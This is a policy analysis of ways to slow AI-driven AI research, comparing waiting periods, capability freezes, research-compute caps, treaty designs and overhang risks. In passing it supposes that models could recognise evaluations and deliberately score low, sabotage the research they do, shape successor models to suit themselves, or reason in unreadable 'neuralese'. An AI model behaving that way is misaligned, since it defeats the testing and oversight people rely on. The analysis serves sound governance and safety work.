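Waiting periods and capability freezes restrict the use of models for AI research. Let C(t) be the ability of a developer's best model at time t. Under a waiting period of length W, the best model available for research has ability C(t − W). This slows the loop in which AI improves AI, because the models doing the research keep improving but always lag behind the newest one. Under a freeze at level F, no model above F may do AI research, so the loop cannot gain speed from more capable models doing the research. The developer could still train and sell stronger models.

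Governments could also block a model altogether. Baig and colleagues built their test partly because safety research is hard to grade automatically, and that difficulty also complicates any decision to unblock a model on safety grounds. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both favour this approach in principle. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that Amodei wants governments to stop models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. OpenAI's leaders wrote on the same day that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

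A waiting period ends on a date, which is easy to check but may come before anyone knows whether the model is safe. A freeze or a block usually ends when the developer meets a safety condition. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If so, either the freeze or block lasts indefinitely or officials lift it on weak evidence. An agreement should at least specify who decides and what happens if they cannot agree.

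### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's waiting period is the most developed of these duties. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He places this at the far end of a range that starts with routine work, such as AI writing code to filter data. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between the two ends.

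Under a proposal quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a developer that has a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could later lengthen this period substantially. The developer could still use the new model for safety work in the meantime. This exception would give safety researchers a head start, but it would require distinguishing safety work from capabilities work, which is also a difficulty with limiting the research share.

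Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei may lengthen it over time, and describes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of commercial pressure. Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems. In the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues during it, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

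A simple calculation shows how a waiting period works. Suppose AI does all the research and the rate of progress is proportional to the ability of the model doing it. If ability doubles every T days without a wait, a wait of W days leaves researchers with a weaker model, and the new doubling time T′ satisfies

T′ = T × 2^(W/T′)

| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
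|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 189 days | 218 days | 235 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days | 72 days |

A 60-day wait lengthens the slower doubling time by about a fifth and the faster one by a factor of two. The rule therefore has a larger effect as research speeds up, which supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But ability still doubles every 60 days in the faster case, so the rule does not stop an explosion.

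More detailed models also give modest delays:

| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14 days | The same two milestones | About 2 and 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
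| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that research continues during the waiting period with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. They note that these delays fall well short of the year or two Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Both sets of estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

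Even these figures may be optimistic. Lifland assumed that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A developer could release a series of slightly better models to its researchers and never trigger the wait. Amodei gives no score for what counts as significant, and Don't Worry About the Vase criticises Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming one. An agreement could count small improvements cumulatively by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a full wait.

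Lifland supports the waiting period despite these objections and wants a longer one. That seems right, because the burden is small and a developer that has practised with a 14-day wait will find it easier to comply with a 90-day one.

### Observed and expected acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

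METR had published its estimate five days earlier, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Under a trigger that required observed acceleration, Anthropic could have argued about that margin for months. A trigger based on expected acceleration let it act without settling the question. But the company bound by the duty also makes the forecast, and a less cautious developer could forecast less acceleration from the same data. An international agreement would do better to set the forecasting method in advance. For example, it could extend the trend of the past year and start the duty if the line crosses the threshold within six months.

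Other companies' thresholds mix the two types. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for models that help each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the first criterion a leading indicator and the second a lagging one.

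The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, had a threshold for models that had substantially sped up AI progress or could do so, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. A separate threshold covered models that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

OpenAI treats a fivefold acceleration as critical, while Google DeepMind set its threshold at twofold, and the companies measure from different starting years. These thresholds cannot serve as a common trigger without a shared baseline.

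### Late triggers and safety margins

The duty can begin after a model has already sped up research, because testing takes time, testers fail to bring out the model's full ability, or the developer uses the model before anyone tests it. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make their behaviour in tests a less reliable guide and could delay the duty in the same way.

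Negotiators can allow for the delay by setting the threshold below the level they worry about:

threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^(delay / doubling time)

Suppose they consider a TasteVal multiplier of 8 dangerous, and it takes three months to test a model and another three to put the duty into effect. With a doubling time of three months, the multiplier would grow fourfold during those six months, so the threshold should be 2. Opus 5.5 already exceeds that, with a multiplier of 2.3.

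If progress slows down, the margin keeps developers under the obligation for longer than necessary. If the doubling time returned to 14 months, models would take 28 months to get from 2 to 8, and the obligation would apply throughout, even though a six-month head start would have been enough. Uncertain scores can extend this period further. A cautious tester who used the top of the interval for Opus 5.5, 4.37, would start the obligation almost three months earlier than one who used the central estimate.

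The reasonable margin depends on the duty. An unnecessary round of tests is a small burden, so the threshold for tests can be low. A developer could lose much of its research to a freeze that comes two years early, and would have a strong reason to dispute the measurements.

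## Five ways to join the two limits

Two agreements can contain the same compute ceiling and the same capability trigger and still treat a developer very differently. Much depends on whether one limit switches the other on, and on what happens when a test gives no clear answer. Most published proposals use one of five designs, or a mixture of them:

- In a filter, compute decides who must submit to testing. A developer whose training run stays below a set size owes nothing further. Above that size, inspectors test the model, and the result decides which duties follow.
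- In a parallel design, the ceiling and the trigger both apply to every developer at all times. Staying under the ceiling doesn't excuse a developer from the trigger, and a reassuring test result doesn't lift the ceiling.
- In an adjustable design, measured capability raises or lowers the ceiling itself.
- In a default design, a strict ceiling applies unless the developer passes its tests. A developer that refuses them, fails them or gets an inconclusive result stays under the strict ceiling.
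- In a sequence, the limits take effect one after another, normally starting with whichever needs the least preparation.

### Conditional and unconditional pacing

Proponents of these proposals mostly call their aim "pacing". Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines this as any intervention that delays the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. Unconditional pacing applies one restriction at a constant strength. Lifland's example is a 10% cap on the share of compute used for AI research throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress. Conditional pacing applies a restriction only while some condition holds, based for example on a capability threshold or the outcome of a risk assessment. Rival companies may therefore face different rules, and a company may be restricted one week but not the next. Lifland also describes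 a "quasi-conditional" form, in which officials change the strength of a restriction in response to events, without a rule written in advance.

Conditional proposals still need a way to restrict compute or some other input. Even if a law requires certain safeguards without mentioning compute, the government has to stop large training runs at any company that hasn't built those safeguards, and someone has to check that none of the company's data centres is carrying one out. Lifland found that every proposal the AI Futures Project had seriously considered needed such a restriction.

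Developers could cross Pachocki's perplexity limit once their monitoring of AI reached an agreed milestone. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied by publishing Anthropic's own record of the same quantity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes shared measures but thinks a complete regime would have to make up for perplexity's drawbacks as a limit.

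The case for conditional pacing is mostly about cost, since slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures, as Fist and colleagues warn.

Unconditional pacing requires companies to give up more, but it is easier to believe. Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous gives its rivals little reason to trust it, whereas a company that slows down today is already making a sacrifice. A pause that starts only when a threshold is crossed could also arrive too suddenly for governments to negotiate an international agreement.

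Gan's economic model gives some support to fixed rules. Among the rules he tested that hold the safety share constant, choosing the share before anyone knows how well safety research will work is only slightly worse than choosing it afterwards. This changes if safety work also makes models more capable, which is a serious exception because safety and capability work are hard to separate.

### A filter: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

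In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and drafted their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set a training compute threshold, decide how to count the compute and revise the threshold over time. Scholefield and colleagues call the threshold an "initial filter".

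A developer above the threshold would have to let the institutes examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. The tests would take place during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the governments in the treaty would have to make sure its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would need both the United States and China. An international research laboratory would get no exemption, although several of the reviewed proposals would give it one.

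The tests would cover more than skill at AI research. The Existential Risk Observatory, where Scholefield and Barten work, describes the treaty as a way to pause AI when its risks, including loss of control, become unacceptable. Negotiators who cared mainly about automated research could keep the treaty's structure and replace the general judgement of risk with a test such as TasteVal.

Scholefield and colleagues give no figure for their threshold. The proposals they reviewed set the threshold for regulation between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, and some add a stricter limit above that threshold. Miotti and Wasil, for example, would regulate runs above 10^21 FLOP and reserve runs above 10^24 for a single international consortium. The MIRI draft likewise has a range of monitored runs below the level at which its ban begins.

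A filter takes little work to run because inspectors can ignore everyone below the threshold, but as software improves, more capable models will fall below it. Miotti and Wasil want governments to review the threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest every couple of months. If software improves 6× a year, a developer just before an annual review could get the same performance from a sixth of the compute that the threshold assumed. Reviews every two months would keep that gap to a factor of at most 6^(1/6), or about 1.35.

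The treaty is also unclear about inconclusive tests. The developer must convince the institutes its model poses no unacceptable risk, but governments must pause development only if the institutes decide that it does pose one. An inconclusive test meets neither condition. Such results could be common, since the UK's institute has said current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

### Parallel and adjustable limits: four options for the United States

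In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues described four options that the US government could adopt without waiting for a treaty. They spent most of a week on the options and presented them as tentative.

| Option | Example of the rule |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones |
| Compute minimums | At least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for openly published safety research |
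| Limit on the models that do research | Only models finished at least nine months ago may do AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors |

The compute minimums are the clearest published case of an adjustable design. Together they take up 95% of a company's compute, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities research and everything else. The company would publish the code and results from the compute it uses for safety projects, with few exceptions, so auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project also improves capabilities. Because the results would be public, the company would gain little by using that compute for commercially valuable research, and outsiders would notice a flagrant breach.

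The government would meanwhile measure capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch index and some private tests that companies cannot prepare for, and use the results to raise or lower the minimums. Lifland and colleagues give no formula for this, so the plan is closer to quasi-conditional pacing, and a company could not tell in advance how much compute it would have to give up for a given score.

Limiting which models may do research is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. It would slow progress and also delay the point at which the AI systems doing the research could sabotage it or shape the next model to suit themselves.

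Lifland and colleagues would ideally want the risk ceiling. A company could earn permission to go faster by showing that its work is safe, and rivals would have a reason to agree on safer methods even if those methods were ten times less efficient. But estimates of existential risk are subjective, so an incompetent or hostile government could misuse this rule more easily than a compute ceiling.

In August the group recommended either the compute minimums or the limit on research models, not both. By late November, elifland and romeo favoured a parallel design that combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period or a capability freeze. They thought the two were close enough in value that campaigners should push for whichever is more feasible if politics allowed only one.

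Amodei's five principles for legislation would also apply side by side, but they lean towards obligations triggered by capability. According to Lifland, Amodei prefers blocking unsafe models to capping research compute.

Measurement matters more in an adjustable design than in a parallel one. A developer that manipulates its tests still faces the full ceiling in a parallel design, but in an adjustable design it also gets a higher ceiling.

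### A strict ceiling by default

Westover examines a strict default, under which a company must argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Companies in other dangerous industries already make such arguments, known as safety cases.

Westover has two main objections. First, the rule focuses on dangerous uses of a model, but a company that never builds a dangerous model can still do harm by discovering methods that others steal. Second, nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under heavy commercial pressure, and Westover expects them to approve dangerous models. Westover is less concerned that auditors might favour some companies over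 others, or hold development back for so long that an adversary gets ahead.

The second objection is weaker against a default that depends only on research ability. Whether a model doubles the pace of research is a narrower question than whether it is safe, and testers can at least collect numbers on it. But they will often get an unclear answer. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, which falls on both sides of a trigger set at 2. Under a parallel design, the company could argue that nobody had shown that the trigger was met, whereas a default design would apply the strict ceiling until better evidence arrived.

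A more technical reason to favour the default design is that it lifts restrictions after low scores, which on one argument are more informative than high ones. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model with a low score on a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. The default design loses this advantage if models recognise tests and deliberately score low.

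The drawback is that some harmless models will face the strict ceiling because their tests were noisy. This gives their developers a strong reason to help the testers get a more precise result, which the other designs mostly don't do.

### Introducing the limits one after another

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three types of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development. Safety gates require a developer to meet a safety standard before going further. Speed limits cap the amount of progress in a given period. Leicht thinks lasting pacing will have to combine all three in sequence.

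Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but Leicht warns that companies can game them fairly easily. Gates and speed limits need good measurements, which take longer to prepare. Leicht expects politicians to become alarmed about the speed of AI fairly soon and to ask for a clever way to slow it. If nobody has one ready, politicians may shut down a laboratory or two, or ban new models.

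Speed limits differ from the other limits in this section because they restrict the rate of change, regardless of the current level. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study them in a theoretical model in which companies learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. They prove that an adaptive cap on the technology's growth rate gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the learning process. This favours an adjustable compute ceiling over a fixed one, though their cap limits the technology directly and a compute ceiling limits only one of its inputs.

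A speed limit on AI would be hard to check because scores on the Epoch index are imprecise. A limit of 8 points a year would roughly halve the recent trend, but the uncertainty interval around a single model's score can also be 8 points wide.

Lifland and colleagues would also introduce their options in order from simplest to most demanding. They say the government could require some form of pacing today with almost no preparation, and they treat the pause as a stopgap until rules exist that allow training to resume. They would later move to an international agreement, such as their Plan A.

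Westover likewise wants stopgaps first, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment. One suggestion is a six-month lag before new models may do AI research. Another is to limit a company's spending on research compute to a fixed amount, equal to 10% of its total compute spending at the end of 2026. If total spending tripled every year, the limit would equal about 3.3% of the total after one year and 1.1% after two.

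Starting with a ceiling makes sense because inspectors can enforce one before they have reliable tests. But the later stages may never arrive, since every developer that expects to fail the tests will want more time to perfect them. To reduce this risk, an agreement could set the date of the next stage in advance and tighten the ceiling if the tests aren't ready by then.

### An invented agreement and four projects

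The following agreement is invented, as are the projects, but the numbers are of a realistic size:

- No training run may exceed 10^25 FLOP.
- A developer's capabilities research share may not exceed 20%.
- If a new model doubles the developer's research pace, the developer must wait 90 days before using it for capabilities research, and its share may not exceed 10%.

Four developers each have a research share of 15%. The pace is how much faster a developer's research goes with the new model than without it, on the same compute.

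| Project | Training run (FLOP) | Research pace |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 times |
| B | 8 × 10^24 | 2.5 times |
| C, a narrow model | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 times |
| D | 8 × 10^24 | Unknown, because the developer refuses testing |

As written, this is a parallel design. The other designs can use almost the same numbers:

- Under the filter, 10^25 FLOP is the size above which testing is compulsory, and larger runs are legal. The wait and the 10% cap apply only to models that inspectors have tested.
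- Under the adjustable design, the ceiling on runs stays where it is, since nobody can measure a model before training it. The cap on the research share becomes 20% divided by the measured pace, which gives 20% for a model that adds nothing and 10% for one that doubles the pace. There is no wait.
- Under the default design, the wait and the 10% cap apply to every new model until a test shows a pace below 2. A run that reaches 10^25 FLOP must stop there, and it may continue only if the partly trained model passes.
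- Under the sequence, the two ceilings start immediately and the trigger starts a year later.

| Project | Filter | Parallel | Adjustable | Default | Sequence, first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Proceeds untested | Proceeds | Proceeds, with a cap of 15.4% | Proceeds after a test | Proceeds |
| B | Proceeds untested | 90-day wait, share cut to 10% | Share cut to 8% | 90-day wait, share cut to 10% | Proceeds |
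| C | Proceeds after a test | Forbidden | Forbidden | Proceeds after a test at 10^25 FLOP | Forbidden |
| D | Proceeds untested | Proceeds, as no clause covers refusal | Proceeds, with the cap still at 20% | 90-day wait, share cut to 10% | Proceeds |

The filter misses B, the project most likely to set off rapid automated research, because B's training run is 20% smaller than the testing threshold. No inspector measures B's effect on research. The inspectors spend their time on C, which barely affects the pace of research.

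Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would cover B for now, but it would also give inspectors more models to test. If software improves 6× a year, a developer could train an equivalent of B with about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP a year later, and with less than 10^24 FLOP a few months after that. It would be better to apply the filter to developers, and to test the best models of any company with more than a certain number of chips, whatever the size of its individual runs.

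The AI Futures Project estimates that research pace varies with compute^0.7, so we can roughly calculate how much the designs slow B. Cutting the share from 15% to 10% multiplies the pace by (10/15)^0.7, or about 0.75. Under the parallel design, B's developer therefore works at 0.75 times its old pace for 90 days, without the new model, and then at 2.5 × 0.75, or about 1.9, times its old pace. The average over the first year is about 1.6 times the old pace. The next table shows how much research B's developer completes in each of the first two years, measured in years of work at the old pace, if no better model arrives.

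| Design | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Parallel | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Adjustable | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Default | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Sequence | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The second-year figure for the sequence assumes that the developer must set the model aside for 90 days when the trigger takes effect. By then the developer has already gained a year and a half of extra research.

None of the designs brings B's developer back to its old pace. That would take a research share of about 4%, because 15% divided by 2.5^(1/0.7) is 4.05%. A model that more than doubles the pace of research outweighs a one-third cut in research compute, even though the duties in the invented agreement look severe.

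D shows a different fault. Under the parallel and adjustable designs, a developer that expects a result like B's does better by refusing the test. Only the default design removes that advantage. The simplest fix is to add one clause from the default design to the parallel design, requiring a developer that refuses testing or gets an inconclusive result to observe the 90-day wait and the 10% cap. The agreement would then restrict B and D but not A, provided A's test was precise enough to rule out a pace of 2. It would still forbid C, so the negotiators would need a narrow exemption for models like it.

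## What happens when only one of the two is limited

A developer can obey an agreement to the letter and still come out of it able to make a sudden jump in capability. The risk of such an overhang gives negotiators a reason to combine the two limits even if they expect nobody to cheat. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on compute multiplied by software efficiency.
2. A limit on one of the two doesn't stop developers from building up the other.
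3. Some of what they build up goes unused while the limit lasts.
4. The limit may end suddenly, because the agreement expires or collapses, or a thief may take what has built up.
5. Whoever holds the unused chips or methods can put them to work quickly, and capability jumps.
6. A limit on the other input slows the build-up, so the jump is smaller.

Steps 4 and 5 follow AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which argues that a limit on training compute leads to faster progress later only if someone suddenly reverses or evades the limit and progress can largely catch up with where it would have been without it.

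Step 3 doesn't always hold. Under a fixed ceiling on run size, developers put each better method into their next permitted run, so methods don't pile up, although chips do if the company keeps buying them. Under a ban on new models, both pile up. The size of the possible jump, in effective compute, is

jump = (compute available ÷ compute used) × (software efficiency available ÷ software efficiency used)

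### Training stops and research continues

Suppose a developer stops training new models but its researchers keep working. If software improves 6× a year, then after one year the developer's next training run would be as good as one six times larger with the old methods, and after two years, as good as one 36 times larger.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pre-training run is a small example. At the same rate, six weeks of research is worth about 1.23 times as much compute, so the run will start late but with better methods. A halt to large runs can even help research slightly. If final runs take about 10% of research and development compute, moving that share to experiments increases the compute for experiments by 11%.

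The temporary pause that Lifland and colleagues proposed for the United States has similar gaps. Companies would use all their compute to serve customers, but they could stockpile training data, and their engineers would still find more efficient ways to run models.

For this reason, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes delaying the use of a model while letting its training continue. The developer would file a fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor and could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and 90 later. annawang decided against also blocking the next stage of training because that would create an algorithmic overhang. Blocking training would also give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

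Unused methods are easier to steal than unused chips, and quicker to use. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in two and a half days. A developer with two years of unused methods could therefore have, within a week, a model as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP without those methods. If the developer had no new methods but could suddenly train with 10^27 FLOP, the run would take about 250 days on the same chips.

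The risk of theft also weakens the case for a pause by one country. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at four to eight months. They think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. If American companies stopped training but kept researching, China could still steal their new methods, though it would have no new American models to copy.

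How much software progress accumulates depends on how much compute the research needs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that software progress depends on compute for experiments, so in its model, slower compute growth also leads to fewer new methods. But this assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is the case that matters most here.

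*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each one. Among improvements that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year. Even so, Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. Negotiators can therefore expect methods to keep improving under a compute ceiling, though more slowly than before.

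### Plan A: compute grows and software waits

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, recommends almost the reverse. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before AI progress runs out of control in the project's default scenario. Companies publish all their AI research, dozens catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends the deal but does not expect governments to adopt it. It does present the deal's effects as predictions.

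Partly for safety, the deal holds back software from about 2030 while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. With more compute, developers can make models more capable by making them larger, while the models still reason in words that people can read. Better software might instead produce smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that nobody can read.

Another reason is political. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the project decided against a full shutdown because it thought such an agreement would not last. In its view, a lasting agreement has to let progress continue and give the public a share of the gains.

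Plan A's compute stock grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, or fivefold. From 2034 to 2040 it grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude, or roughly 1.3 to 2 times a year. Forethought combined this schedule with the project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table works through the calculation, using 0.2 for the later years:

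| Start of year | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an explosion compared with 2030 | Duration, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5× | 3× | 4 months |
| 2032 | 25× | 9.5× | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 2033 | 126× | 29× | 12 days |
| 2034 | 630× | 91× | 4 days |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 625× | 14 hours |

Forethought rounds these figures to a 100-fold increase in compute by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040, which would make an explosion 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. It compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder stacked inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates.

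The speeds in the table are model estimates, and they stretch a rule about tenfold changes across a 10,000-fold one. Tadepalli uses an exponent of 0.45 for research compute. With that exponent, 10,000 times as much compute makes research only 63 times as fast, so the year shrinks to about six days. (This leaves out the extra AI researchers that the chips could run.)

Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. If an explosion needed ten rounds of training, each lasting at least a week however many chips the developer had, it would take at least ten weeks. The figure of 14 hours is therefore hard to believe. But the criticism doesn't depend on that figure, since governments would also struggle to respond in ten weeks.

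Plan A also leaves software unused. Companies may research new algorithms as long as they publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to implement. A country or company that broke the deal could implement all the forbidden ones at once. Both fractions in the formula above grow.

Forethought concludes that the pause becomes less stable each year, because more companies and countries have enough chips for a rapid intelligence explosion, and each has a reason to move first if it suspects a rival will. It also concludes that if the deal fails, the race that follows will be faster and more dangerous than the one the deal prevented.

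How serious this is depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Forethought accepts that dry tinder adds little risk if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. It matters much more if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, because Plan A might then create the danger it is meant to remove.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

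The AI Futures Project anticipated this criticism. Lifland and colleagues, each of whom worked on Plan A or belongs to the project, acknowledged in August that compute kept out of capabilities work could cause a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolved. They said this risk had led them to propose "mutually assured compute destruction".

Under this arrangement, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one side caught the other breaking the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

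Forethought sees three difficulties. A country would have to detect a violation almost at once, because a delay of even a few days could let the explosion finish first. It would have to destroy the chips just as quickly, even if the violator had disabled the shut-off and sent troops to defend the sites. It would also have to be willing to destroy them.

The last of these is the most serious. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. Compute destruction works only if the injured side attacks, even though the other side would then retaliate by destroying the injured side's data centres.

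In the Plan A figures that Forethought uses, the United States holds 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China holds 20%. Both also keep some chips in storage, beyond the reach of an attack, but the United States has 80% of those and China 8%. If each side destroyed the other's working chips, China would drop from about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth. A Chinese government that responded to an American violation as planned would therefore leave itself further behind. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then could make up most of the economy.

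As one fix, Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then ruin two economies. This would be a reasonable trade only with far better detection than anyone has demonstrated.

Forethought leans towards a different plan, which is to stop building chips and chip factories at first and raise capability slowly through software, but it isn't sure this is safer. The plan in effect puts a ceiling on total compute and adds supervision of what better methods make possible, so it is close to a layered agreement. Its main drawbacks are that models might reason in neuralese and that methods leak easily to covert projects.

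Forethought's best argument for limiting only compute is that this is easier to reverse. If the software route turned out to be dangerous, governments could bring more chips online. If they had instead let chips multiply and then learned that nobody could destroy them in time, they would have to persuade the chips' owners to give up hugely valuable property.

### Research caps compared with waiting periods

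Slower research leaves less to accumulate, and there are several ways to slow it. In late November, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean compared a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research with waiting periods and capability freezes. They rated the cap as similarly good or slightly better, but said they might well change their minds.

A compute cap slows research from its first day because it leaves fewer chips for experiments, training and research agents. A waiting period withholds only the newest models, so it slows a developer only slightly while people still do much of the research, and more as AI takes over the work. Lifland and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled a nine-month wait, which allowed faster progress than their compute minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

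In the AI Futures Project's models, a 15% cap causes about a year of delay, and a wait of 60 to 90 days causes about two months of delay up to full automation of AI research. These rules differ too much in strictness for a fair comparison, so the next table compares the 15% cap with a nine-month wait, using the simple relations from earlier sections. It assumes that AI does all the research and that the cap makes research 2.8 times slower.

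| Time for ability to double, with no limit | With a 15% cap | With a nine-month wait | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 504 days | 322 days | 667 days |
| 30 days | 84 days | 129 days | 207 days |
| 10 days | 28 days | 87 days | 125 days |

The cap slows research by the same factor in every row. The wait slows it less than the cap does in the first row and about three times as much as the cap in the last.

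Allowing only models at a frozen level of ability to do research eventually slows progress more than either of the other measures. If ability would otherwise have doubled every 30 days, the next three doublings under the freeze take about 43, 87 and 173 days. These figures assume fixed compute. If the developer keeps adding chips, it can run more copies of the permitted models and recover some of the lost speed.

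Waiting periods and freezes also delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage the research they do, a benefit the table doesn't show. This is partly why elifland and romeo would ideally combine them with a cap, which slows research sooner.

### How much of the overhang a second limit removes

A second limit removes the overhang only if it stops chips or methods from accumulating. A limit that only restricts their use leaves them in place. Suppose that without any limit a developer's compute triples each year and its software improves 6× a year. After two years, in effective compute and with the starting level set to 1, different rules give:

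| Rule | Best permitted model | Best possible model | Jump if the rule ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new models | 1 | 324 | 324× |
| Larger runs allowed, new methods not used | 9 | 324 | 36× |
| Fixed ceiling on runs, new methods used | 36 | 324 | 9× |
| No new chips, new methods used | 36 | 36 | None |
| No new chips and no new models | 1 | 36 | 36× |
| As above, with research at half speed | 1 | 6 | 6× |

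Stopping the growth of chips cuts the jump in capability after a ban on new models from 324-fold to 36-fold, and also halving the pace of research cuts it to 6-fold. To remove the jump, the agreement would have to stop research or let developers use what they find during the ban. If developers can use their findings, there is no jump afterward, but capability has already risen 36-fold by the time the ban ends.

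The cap on the research share is a partial exception, because a developer cannot later use results from experiments it never ran. When the cap ends, research returns to its old speed but starts behind where it would have been without the cap, and the developer has no stockpile of finished methods to apply.

A company can still accumulate chips under the cap, though. If its compute triples during a year under the cap, a later explosion will have three times as much compute at each level of capability and will run about 3^0.7 = 2.2 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take five and a half months. The cap would therefore delay the explosion by a year but shorten it by about six and a half months. Lifland and colleagues think time is most valuable late in an explosion, when more capable AI systems can help with safety research, so the time lost could matter more than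 the year gained.

A waiting period limits this damage if it outlasts the cap. Suppose a developer's models would double in ability every 30 days without a waiting period, and a nine-month wait lengthens that to 129 days. Tripling the developer's compute then shortens the doubling time to about 97 days, which makes research 1.3 times as fast, compared with 2.2 times without the wait. This is probably the best reason to combine the two rules, but the wait gives no protection if a developer secretly ignores it or the whole agreement collapses.

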